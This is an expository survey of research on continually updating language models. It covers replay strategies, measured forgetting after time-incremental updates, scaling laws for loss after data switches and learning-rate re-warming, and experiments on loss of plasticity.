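More recent methods choose which old text to replay. *When to Review* (2026) uses spaced repetition, as flashcard software does, and replays examples the model finds hard sooner than those it remembers well. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores old and new examples to choose which go into each training batch. A new example scores highly if the model predicts it much worse than a specialist model trained only on the new text does. An old example scores highly if the model now predicts it worse than the original model did. At first the model has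 forgotten nothing, so new text fills the batches, and old text is added as forgetting appears. When a 12-billion-weight model was updated on legal text, its general loss rose 43% less with this method than with a fixed 10% replay, and it learned the legal text equally well.

The method needs an extra specialist model and more computation to score the candidates. Thede and colleagues tested it on changes of subject and language. Updates over time might expose a weakness, because the method uses the original model as the standard for old text. It would count a rising loss on an obsolete PyTorch page as forgetting, just as it would a rising loss on algebra.

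### Six recent models, updated once

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) started with six finished open models: two OLMo2 models, three Llamas and Gemma-3-1B. They had 1 to 8 billion weights and had already been trained on 2 to 15 trillion tokens. The standard update was 6 billion tokens of educational web pages from after each model's knowledge cutoff, with no deliberate replay of earlier training data.

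Average accuracy on 13 standard benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. The largest losses were on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, where OLMo2-7B fell from 64% to 58%. On questions generated from daily news, five of the six models improved for events both after and before the cutoff. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gains were 0.043 for the later events and 0.027 for the earlier ones. Models trained on the most text per weight tended to gain the least.

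The updated models also improved by an average of 0.028 on questions about news published after their new training text ended, so some of the gain probably isn't knowledge of new events. They may have acquired better background knowledge, or just become better at answering this kind of question. The results use the best learning rate for each model, so they look somewhat better than a developer could expect from a first attempt.

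The results depended heavily on the learning rate, and the benchmarks would not have shown which rate was best for the news questions. Gemma-3-1B did best on those questions at a rate of 0.00003. At ten times that rate, its benchmark average rose from 0.46 to 0.52, but its overall score on the news questions fell slightly below the original model's. Training large adapters (rank 128 or more) worked about as well as updating all the weights.

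### Answers gained and lost

An average can stay the same while many individual answers change. Öncel and colleagues counted how many news questions each model got right only after the update (gained) and how many it got right only before (lost). For events before the cutoff, which the original models had a chance to learn about, the percentages of all questions are:

| Model | True/false: gained | Lost | Net | Multiple choice: gained | Lost | Net |
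|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 | 7.8 | 5.7 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 | 15.1 | 11.7 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 | 8.2 | 10.8 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | +0.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest case. Its true/false accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, but out of 13,442 questions it lost about 1,140 correct answers and gained about 1,100. Across 191 comparisons, models that gained more answers also tended to lose more, at a rate of roughly 0.6 lost for each additional one gained. (The exact percentages need some caution. The table implies a gain of 16.7 points for OLMo2-7B, whereas the same paper's accuracy figures show a rise from 62% to 69%.)

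Not every lost answer is lost knowledge, because a model can guess right once and wrong the next time. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that two models answering true/false questions at random would appear to show 25% forgetting. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know, and its guesses before and after the update are independent, the expected share of answers lost by chance is

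$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1}$$

where a is accuracy and k is the number of options. Llama-3.1-8B was right about 74% of the time before and after, which gives 0.26 × 0.26, or 6.8%. Only 1.7 of its 8.5 points of forgetting would then be real.

That correction is probably too strong for a light update. For Gemma-3-1B on multiple-choice questions, the formula predicts that the model would lose 13% of its answers by chance alone, but it lost only 4%. It must have repeated many of its earlier guesses, so the guesses were not independent. The share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B lost knowledge is therefore probably between 1.7% and 8.5%. Someone who relied on a lost answer would notice the change whether the model had known the answer or guessed it.

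### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Li and colleagues call replay essential, whereas Öncel and colleagues report no catastrophic forgetting without it. The biggest difference between the two studies is how much further training the models had. In Li and colleagues' larger TiC-LM runs, the updates contain three times as many tokens as the initial training. For the six open models in Öncel and colleagues' study, the standard update is at most 0.3% of the original training.

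The number of updates also matters. Li and colleagues chose their settings using only the first ten months, and over that period the best fixed peak learning rate without replay left an excess loss on older months of 0.002. Over the full sequence, the same setting left 0.072, a problem that a short experiment would have missed. Öncel and colleagues updated Llama-3.2-3B three times in a row, on half a year of text each time, and its score on events before the cutoff only fell from 0.536 to 0.535. This is encouraging, but three updates are too few to rule out the slow buildup of excess loss that Li and colleagues saw over 113.

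Recrawled pages provide some hidden replay of older data. In the dumps that Öncel and colleagues used, only about 30% to 40% of the addresses were new. The rest had been crawled before, and their pages may not have changed, so a model updated on 2025 text is also retrained on a good deal of older material. The researchers consider this the main reason that scores on older events improved.

But hidden replay cannot fully explain the disagreement, because TiC-LM also has it. TiC-LM removes duplicate pages within each month but not across months. The difference may depend on the age of the data, since a crawl from early 2024 probably repeats much of 2023 but far less of 2013. One side experiment suggests that the repeated pages matter. When Li and colleagues also removed duplicates across ten-month windows, the loss on current NumPy documentation rose from 0.038 to 0.088, even though replay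 made up half of each update. The loss on changed Wikipedia passages fell slightly, so repetition does not always help.

The two studies measure forgetting differently, but they mostly agree where their measures overlap. The TiC-LM model without replay had the highest loss on old web text, but its score on the 22 benchmark tasks rose from 48.5 before its first update to 49.6. Its loss on unchanged Wikipedia passages was also close to that of models with replay. Li and colleagues suggest that part of the loss on old web pages may reflect factors such as changes in formatting. Benchmark averages can thus stay level or rise while a model gets worse at predicting text from ten years ago.

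### From web pages to users

Both studies trained on text that was archived before the experiment began. Output from a model's 2019 version could not appear in the 2020 dump, so neither study tests the feedback loops of performative prediction. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) accordingly classes TiC-LM as training on off-policy data, meaning text the model did not generate itself. It lists separate benchmarks for learning from user feedback, such as MemoryBench, which simulates the users and stores what the system learns in memory instead of weights.

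Both studies also update base models, which predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Öncel and colleagues later instruction-tuned two of their updated models, which kept their gains on recent news, but this approach requires repeating the assistant training after each update. A chat model that learned from its users' conversations and ratings would instead be updated after its assistant training. It would have no recrawled pages to act as replay, and its developer might not be allowed to keep old conversations. Neither study measured whether repeated updates weaken a model's refusals or honesty.

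## Fitted laws for loss after the first training run

The experiments with repeated updates measured forgetting after the training was over. A developer would rather predict it, and for a first training run developers can already predict the loss with scaling laws. A scaling law is an equation fitted to the losses of small runs and then extended to larger ones. The best-known example is the Chinchilla law of 2022:

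$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{N^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and tokens. The other letters are positive constants that researchers find by fitting. If α were 0.3, for example, each doubling of the data would shrink the second term by about a fifth.

These laws are fitted to the final losses of finished runs, which makes them hard to use for anyone who wants to continue a run. Most runs follow a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly until a planned last step. In *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) point out that constants fitted to completed cosine schedules don't work well for other schedules, or even for the same schedule stopped early. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025)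 tested the effect of stopping early by comparing a model trained for 40 billion tokens on a complete schedule with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run. The two scored within 0.4 points of each other on general benchmarks. But after the same fine-tuning, the model from the complete schedule solved 18% of easy competition mathematics problems within 16 attempts, while the checkpoint solved 9%.

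### Learning rates and re-warming

A high learning rate moves the weights quickly but keeps them bouncing around the low points of the loss, and lowering the rate lets them settle. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, added this effect to the part of the scaling law that depends on data:

$$L = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far, which roughly tracks how far the weights have moved. S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen, a process called annealing. The loss lags behind the learning rate, so the effect of each decrease on S₂ builds up over the next thousand steps or so.

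For a model with 594 million weights and a peak rate of 0.0002, the fitted constants are L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, α = 0.550 and C = 0.411. After 20,000 steps at the peak rate, S₁ is 4 and the loss is 2.83. Lowering the rate to zero eventually brings S₂ to 0.2 and reduces the loss by about 0.08. Tripling the length of the run at the peak rate would reduce it by 0.09. Because a short decay helps almost as much, it makes sense to decay the rate before releasing a model.

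When training resumes, engineers raise the decayed learning rate to get the model learning again, which they call re-warming. In the equation, an increase in the rate counts as a negative decrease, so returning to the peak cancels the whole 0.08 gain before the new data have any effect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that re-warming can also make forgetting worse.

They also tried "infinite" learning-rate schedules, which warm up only once, hold the rate constant for most of the run, and then decay it quickly to produce a finished model. The next update starts from the checkpoint saved before that decay, so it needs no re-warming. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) tested this on image models trained first on ImageNet and then on Places2, a collection of scenes. Without replay, the infinite schedule preserved more accuracy on ImageNet than a cosine schedule, but the cosine schedule was better on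 the current dataset.

Loss is quite predictable even when the learning rate is re-warmed repeatedly. Tissue and colleagues fitted their equation to two runs in which the learning rate never rose after the initial warm-up, then used it to predict loss in runs three times as long, including one in which the rate rose and fell several times. The predictions for the new schedules were off by about 0.2% on average. However, all these runs used the same training data throughout.

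### One switch of data

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, extended the equation to a model that switches once from an old dataset to a new one. Most of their experiments switch from FineWeb, a general web collection, to Knowledge-Pile, which is more specialised. For each switch, they trained two other models for comparison, one that stayed on the old data and one that used the new data from the start. Both had the same learning rates as the model that switched. After the switch, that model's loss moved away from the loss curve of the first comparison model and towards that of the second.

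That suggests starting with the loss the model would have had if the old data had continued. It follows the earlier equation, with S₁ now covering both stages:

$$L_{\text{base}} = L_0 + A\,(S_{\text{old}} + S)^{-\alpha} - C_1 S_2^{\text{old}} - C_2 S_2^{\text{new}}$$

S_old is the summed learning rate before the switch, and S is the sum since then. The C₁ and C₂ terms give the effect of annealing (lowering the learning rate) before and after the switch, respectively. They need separate constants because annealing on either dataset reduces the loss on that dataset more than annealing on the other does.

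The remaining term is the distribution shift. To isolate it, Wang and colleagues held the learning rate constant, switched datasets at several different points in training, and subtracted the base curve from each result. The differences nearly coincided wherever the switch took place, and they fitted

$$\Delta L = B\left(1 - (1 + E\,S)^{-\beta}\right)$$

The term is zero at the switch, rises quickly and then slowly levels off at B. The constants E and β set how fast this happens. The equation uses the summed learning rate because a step at a low rate moves the weights less and so causes less shift. The shift raises the loss on old data and lowers it on new data.

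The full equation is L_base + ΔL. It fits the measured curves closely (R² is 0.994 for old data and 0.999 for new, where 1 is a perfect fit) and predicted losses under schedules not used in the fitting. The shift was nearly the same for models with 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion weights. If a published model's training history is secret, S_old can be fitted as another constant. When fitted this way to the earlier part of Llama-3.2-1B's further training on legal text, the equation predicted the loss in the later part.

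### Recovering the old loss

After a switch to new data, the shift term raises the loss on old data, while the base term keeps falling because the model also learns some general skills from the new data. The old-data loss may rise and then come back down. Wang and colleagues call the number of steps it needs to return to its starting value the turning length. The old-data loss can't fall below the level it would reach with endless training on the new data alone. If the loss was already below that level at the switch, the model has passed the critical point and can never recover its old loss by training on the new data.

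The published constants for a 106-million-weight model are enough to locate the critical point. With a constant learning rate and no replay, the loss on the old data is

$$L = 3.067 + 0.480\,(S_{\text{old}} + S)^{-0.510} + 0.265\left(1 - (1 + 99.35\,S)^{-\beta}\right)$$

With endless training on the new data, this loss approaches 3.067 + 0.265 = 3.332. At the standard learning rate of 0.0002, the model's first training run reaches that value after about 16,000 steps, or 64 billion tokens, which is the critical point. The published equation has no value for β, so the next table uses an assumed value of 0.5. It shows the loss of two models, one that switches before the critical point and one that switches after it.

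| Steps after the switch | Old-data loss, switch at 10,000 steps | Old-data loss, switch at 40,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.404 | 3.233 |
| 1,000 | 3.595 | 3.438 |
| 10,000 | 3.550 | 3.462 |
| 40,000 | 3.471 | 3.439 |
| 100,000 | 3.425 | 3.414 |
| No limit | 3.332 | 3.332 |

Most of the damage occurs in the first 1,000 steps. The model that switched early recovers only after about 174,000 steps, 17 times as many as it took before the switch. With β = 0.3, it would need about 100,000 steps. The other model never gets back to 3.233.

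Most current models have trained on far more than 64 billion tokens. The six open models that Öncel and colleagues updated had seen at least 2 trillion, so with these constants they would be well past the critical point. But halving B roughly quadruples the first-stage training that a model can have and still recover. New web pages that closely resemble the old ones might have a B small enough to keep even a heavily trained model below the critical point.

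Replay should reduce the shift, so Wang and colleagues multiply the shift by 1 − e^(−3.238r), where r is the share of new data in the mixture. This part of the law looks doubtful. When a quarter of the data is replayed (r = 0.75), it removes only 5% of the shift. When Ibrahim and colleagues made English text a quarter of the mixture during training on German, it removed nearly 90% of the rise in English loss. No positive value of the constant can reproduce that result, because the formula always leaves at least 75% of the shift when 75% of the data is new. The replay terms may contain a misprint, since the companion equation for new data, as printed, also gives losses far below zero.

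### Loss potential

The equation also helps engineers choose which checkpoint to update. Wang and colleagues define a model's loss potential as its final learning rate divided by its peak rate, so it ranges from 1 for a model that stopped at the peak rate to 0 for one whose rate fell to zero. Models with a high potential ended up with lower losses on the new data, whether or not the engineers re-warmed the learning rate first. Annealing lowers the new-data loss more when the model is training on new data, so it is better to save the decay for the update. A higher rate also makes S larger, and the model learns more from the same number of steps.

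They recommend that developers of open models also release a version with a high loss potential for others to train further. The best potential is lower if the developer cares more about keeping the old loss down.

For a product that keeps learning, this suggests keeping two versions of the model. Engineers would keep training one indefinitely at a fairly high learning rate and periodically anneal a copy for users. Evaluators could then test a frozen copy of CodeBot, but users would not get the version that learns from them.

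### Converting a checkpoint into compute

Wang and colleagues' equation predicts loss for a given learning rate, but an engineer first has to choose one. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (Zhou, Diao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update to its weights) without trial runs on the large model.

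They first train models with 100 million and 500 million weights on the new data from scratch, using nine combinations of learning rate and batch size. For each level of loss, they find the combination that reaches it with the least compute. As training goes on, the best learning rate falls and the best batch size grows. They also fit the usual relation between loss L and compute C, L = L₀ + αC^(−γ).

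Next they measure the large model's loss on the new data before the update, L_init, and solve the same relation for compute:

$$C_{\text{pre}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{L_{\text{init}} - L_0}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

C_pre, the equivalent compute, is an estimate of the compute needed to reach that loss by training on the new data alone. The fitted curves give the best learning rate and batch size for the sum of C_pre and the compute planned for the update.

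The main test used an 8-billion-weight model that had already trained on 6 trillion tokens. The update used 55 billion tokens, 82% of them general web text and the rest mathematics and code. The model's initial loss of 2.08 corresponded to 7.0×10²⁰ operations, and the update required another 2.1×10²¹. For the combined 2.8×10²¹ operations, the method gave a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 768. The model updated with these settings averaged 51.3 on the benchmarks, the best of five settings tested. Three others scored 51.0 or 51.1, so the choice mattered little within a broad range. Only a learning rate ten times higher did much worse, at 47.6. The search took 92% less compute than trying nine settings on the large model would have.

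### A 400-fold gap

Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so pretraining used about 6 × 8 billion × 6 trillion = 2.9×10²³ operations. That is over 400 times the model's equivalent compute. In effect, the method treats a model trained on 6 trillion tokens as if it had been trained on about 15 billion tokens of the new mixture.

Unfamiliar subject matter can't account for most of this gap, because the new mixture is mostly general web text. Part of the gap comes from defining equivalent compute as the least compute needed to reach a given loss. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 6 trillion tokens uses more than that minimum. Extrapolation probably adds a lot more to the gap, because near L₀ a tiny change in loss corresponds to a huge change in compute. If γ were 0.1, a 400-fold difference in compute would produce only a 1.8-fold difference in the loss above L₀. A modest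 error in a curve fitted to small models could therefore change the estimate of equivalent compute by a large factor. Equivalent compute is useful as a position on that curve, but it is a poor measure of how much the model has learned.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether their estimate of equivalent compute was better than simpler ones. Settings based on it scored 51.3, compared with 51.1 for settings meant to reflect the real pretraining compute and 50.4 for settings meant to ignore pretraining. These comparisons are weaker than they look, because the tested settings don't all follow from the published formulas. The formulas give a batch size of about 740 if pretraining is ignored, but the test used 256. They give a learning rate of about 0.0000001 if the full pretraining compute is counted, which would hardly change the model, but the test used 0.00002.

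Under the same formulas, each doubling of total compute cuts the best learning rate by about 60%. After repeated updates on similar text, the rate would soon be too low for the model to learn much. When the data change, the model's loss on the new data is higher, so its equivalent compute is smaller and the recommended rate rises again. Each test involved only one update, so it is unclear whether this would keep a model learning over dozens of them. The method also doesn't account for the loss on old data, so nothing in it limits forgetting.

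### Models trained through four stages

Neither of these laws covers fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which a chat model also goes through. Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 models, mostly with 1 billion or 4 billion weights, to see how the stages interact. They pretrained the models on educational web pages and continued training them on mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the models on worked answers to mathematics questions and, in many cases, used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

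More pretraining soon brought little benefit. The 1-billion-weight model's accuracy on general benchmarks rose from 46% after 20 billion tokens to 52% after 80 billion, but by less than one point over the next 80 billion. Its mathematics scores after the later stages levelled off at about the same amount of pretraining. Some scores on reasoning tasks outside mathematics fell when pretraining went beyond 160 billion tokens.

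Continuing on mathematics caused forgetting, and replay reduced it. The next table shows how often a 1-billion-weight model solved grade-school mathematics problems after fine-tuning, depending on what its 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining contained:

| Mathematics tokens | Replayed web tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.0% |
| 50 billion | None | 19.3% |
| 48.4 billion | 1.6 billion | 16.2% |
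| 42 billion | 8 billion | 21.0% |
| 34 billion | 16 billion | 15.2% |

Qi and colleagues recommend about 5% replay on this basis. The best mixture contains 16% replay, though its 8 billion tokens are 5% of the 160 billion used in pretraining. The scores go down, up and down again as replay increases, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

The value of each later stage depended on the ones before it. Without the extra mathematical text, reinforcement learning sometimes left a model worse than fine-tuning alone, but its benefit grew with the amount of that text. Repeating the fine-tuning examples up to about eight times improved mathematics scores, while scores on other kinds of reasoning peaked after two to four repetitions. Heavily fine-tuned models gained less from reinforcement learning. A sum of learning rates can't represent such interactions. Qi and colleagues also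 caution that a lower loss after these stages doesn't necessarily mean better problem-solving, so an accurate forecast of loss may be of little use in predicting what users will notice.

### From one switch to many

The general form of a scaling law seems to hold after one change of data if researchers fit new constants. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reuses Tissue and colleagues' annealing term, with its own constants, for models that continue training on text and images. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) studies models trained on short texts and then on long ones. Its law predicts the logarithm of a version of perplexity designed for long texts. The law has the same form as the Chinchilla law, except that short and long texts each have their own data term and constants. The researchers tested it on a model more than three times as large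 as any used to fit it, but they describe it as valid only over a finite range.

There is less agreement about how much the starting checkpoint matters. Wang and colleagues found the same shift wherever the switch took place. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, object that most laws for continued pretraining assume a fixed amount of earlier training. They made that amount a variable and fitted their law to models trained on 15 and 31 pretraining tokens per weight. It predicted the loss of models trained on 279 tokens per weight better than an earlier law did. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that further training brings diminishing returns when the starting model has already been trained for very long. Work on "catastrophic overtraining", in which long pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune, also suggests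 that the starting checkpoint matters.

There appears to be no published law for a model's loss over many successive switches of data. The closest is in Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, which cycles models through eight languages up to 48 times and fits a law relating a model's size to the point at which it starts to lose plasticity. That law doesn't predict the loss itself. If the effect of new data never depended on the starting checkpoint, as in Wang and colleagues' equation, there would be no such point.

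One could extend that equation by adding a shift term for every switch. Each term has three constants, so TiC-LM's 113 monthly updates would need 339 constants for each dataset whose loss was being predicted. The extension would also need a rule for combining the shifts, which might add up if the data kept changing in one direction but partly cancel if old topics came back. For a system that learns from its users, the constants would also keep going out of date, because fitting them takes a stretch of training on the new data. By the time engineers had fitted the constants for March, CodeBot would already be learning from what programmers did in April.

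## Experiments on losing the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is harder to measure than forgetting. Researchers can show what an updated model has forgotten by repeating an old test. To show that it has become worse at learning, they have to give it a fixed amount of training on something new and compare the result with that of an earlier version or a fresh network given the same training.

A study of one finished training run can't detect plasticity loss. In an ordinary run, the training loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. That could happen because the network has already learned most of what the data offer or because it has become bad at learning, and the loss curve can look similar either way. The shrinking learning rate also slows the last part of the run. The developer then freezes the weights, and no later test requires them to change. If the checkpoints were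 saved, a second experiment could test for plasticity loss by training copies of an early one and a late one on the same new material.

### Warm starts

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found an early sign of the problem. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then on the whole collection. They trained a second network on the whole collection from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the first network classified 74.4% of unseen images correctly and the second 78.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. Forgetting can't explain the gap, because the second round of training included all the earlier images.

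Even a few passes through the first half of the data did some damage. Certain learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but then training took about as long as it did from random weights, and the final weights were not much like the network's starting weights. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, was barely affected.

Ash and Adams's remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training. This closed most of the gap, and the network still trained faster than a fresh one.

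### Two thousand image tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran much longer sequences of tasks. Each task was to distinguish two of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photograph collection, so one might be cats and houses and the next stop signs and school buses. For each pair, they trained the network for 250 passes through 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others. They reset the output layer for every task but kept all the other weights. Later pairs are no harder than earlier ones on average, so falling accuracy means the network is learning less well.

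On early tasks, networks trained with ordinary backpropagation (the standard way of computing weight updates) classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen to about the level of a linear model, or below it, at every learning rate tried. With some settings, accuracy rose at first, so a short experiment would have shown improvement instead of decline.

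In another experiment, a network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time, always training on all the classes so far. At first it did better than networks retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Another experiment trained a simulated robot to walk using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use on chat models. The robot's performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million it failed every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed.

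Dohare and colleagues found that many units (artificial neurons) in the failing networks had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active. The weights had kept growing. The units' outputs had also become more alike, which lowered the stable rank, the number of independent patterns needed to account for 99% of a layer's activity. If 512 units all rise and fall together, the layer has a stable rank of about 1 and passes very little information to later layers.

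These are correlations, but the effects of different training methods are consistent with them. L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, preserved plasticity on the ImageNet tasks, and so did shrink and perturb. The Adam optimizer, dropout and normalization, all popular techniques, made the loss of plasticity worse.

The best results came from continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few little-used units. After each ordinary weight update, it does the following in every hidden layer:

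1. It adds one to each unit's age and updates the unit's utility, a running average of how strongly the unit affects the next layer:

$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here h is the unit's output and the w_k are its outgoing weights.

2. It counts the units older than a maturity threshold, multiplies that number by a small replacement rate ρ, and adds the result to a running total.
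3. Once the total exceeds 1, it picks the mature unit with the lowest utility, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. It then subtracts 1 from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the network's answers until training changes them. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the maturity threshold it would be the next unit replaced. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, ρ was 0.00001, which replaces about one unit in a 512-unit layer every 200 updates. That was enough to eliminate the gap between the incrementally trained network and the retrained ones.

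### Language models that train for too long

For language models, the closest equivalent is testing whether longer pretraining makes later training less effective. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OLMo-1B, an open model with published checkpoints. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on chat data, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its overall performance was similar to that of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining. A 7-billion-weight OLMo model showed no sign of it up to 3 trillion tokens.

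Springer and colleagues argue that longer pretraining can make a fine-tuned model worse because the model grows more sensitive to changes in its weights. They pretrained small models (15 to 90 million weights) on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise raised perplexity, and the same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so the fine-tuned model improves too. Later, the added sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and the fine-tuned model gets worse.

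They also analyse a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. If noise of size γ then hits its weights, learning the nth feature changes the loss by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

where d is the network's width and σ_n is the feature's strength. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 can still lower the loss, but learning one of strength 1 raises it by at least 1. Weak features come last, so long training mostly adds features that cost more than they are worth once the weights change.

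It is debatable whether this is plasticity loss, but both forgetting and plasticity loss seem to be involved. Most of the damage is to old abilities, which is forgetting. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that overtrained models are if anything more plastic, since they change too readily. But OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions, the skill it was being fine-tuned on. In the small models, performance on two of the fine-tuning tasks also eventually declined with more pretraining, even at the best learning rate for each model.

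Rofin and colleagues also blame the decay of the learning rate more than the number of tokens. They measured sharpness, roughly how much a small change in the weights changes the model's predictions. In the open model SmolLM3-3B, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and shot up when the rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This agrees with the finding of Wang and colleagues that a checkpoint saved before the decay is a better one to update. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their small runs and still found more sensitivity after more tokens. (A longer run does also spend more steps at low rates.)

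If sharpness makes models forget, developers can train them to be less sharp. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests an optimizer that looks for the small weight change that would raise the loss most and trains the model to withstand it. In a 60-million-weight model fine-tuned on code, this cut the rise in pretraining loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Using the optimizer on OLMo-2-1B for only 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training, made the model forget 31% less when fine-tuned on mathematics.

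Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, helps a model learn a new task. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay. For a 1-billion-weight model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning.

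### Plasticity over hundreds of language tasks

Those studies fine-tune a model once. The longest test on a stream of natural text is the eight-language cycle of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, in which a model gets 5 billion tokens of one language at a time. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and threw the copy away. All the models, from 5 million to 314 million weights, eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The number of language tasks before the decline sets in follows

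$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where P is the number of weights, not counting the embeddings that represent tokens. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. In tokens, the formula gives:

| Weights | Tokens before the decline | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 27 million | 91 billion | 3,400 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
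| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
| 70 billion | 60 trillion | 860 |

The last three rows are extrapolations, and the one for 70 billion weights describes a model more than 200 times larger than the largest tested. The figures for 1 and 7 billion weights, however, agree with what Springer and colleagues saw in OLMo. Some current models would already be past the limit, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Öncel and colleagues found that heavily pretrained models tend to learn less from new text, which is consistent with this, although Llama-3.1-8B was an exception.

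The decline is slow, however. At first, practice on other languages makes Vietnamese easier to learn, and the formula only marks the point where this improvement stops. For the 27-million-weight model, that point is about 91 billion tokens, but the model didn't become a worse learner than it had been after its first cycle until 320 billion. The changes were also small, a few percent or less for the larger models, unlike the collapse of the walking robot.

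The internal signs of plasticity loss that Dohare and colleagues found were unreliable in these models. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer ended up dormant. But in the 12-million-weight model, which lost more plasticity, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-weight model, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while learning got worse. To find out whether a model is losing plasticity, an engineer still has to train a copy and measure how well it learns.

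Other results suggest that the problem may be milder in practice. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that most experiments switch tasks abruptly, whereas, for example, word meanings change over years. They gave a small network images of digits with random labels and drew new labels for each task. With sudden switches, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels gradually into the next, most of this decline disappeared. A small language model on an artificial cipher task behaved similarly.

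Gradual change can't fully protect a model's ability to learn, though. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three of their smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, with no switches, and these lost plasticity too. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens, instead of 320 billion, before it learned worse than it had at the start.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) comes closest to a negative result in a modern chat model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on mathematics, then programming, then general questions, with 20 passes through each dataset, and the later tasks became only mildly harder to fit. Three tasks may be too few to reveal a larger decline, since Dohare and colleagues saw some networks improve before they declined.

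### New learning rules, or just bigger models?

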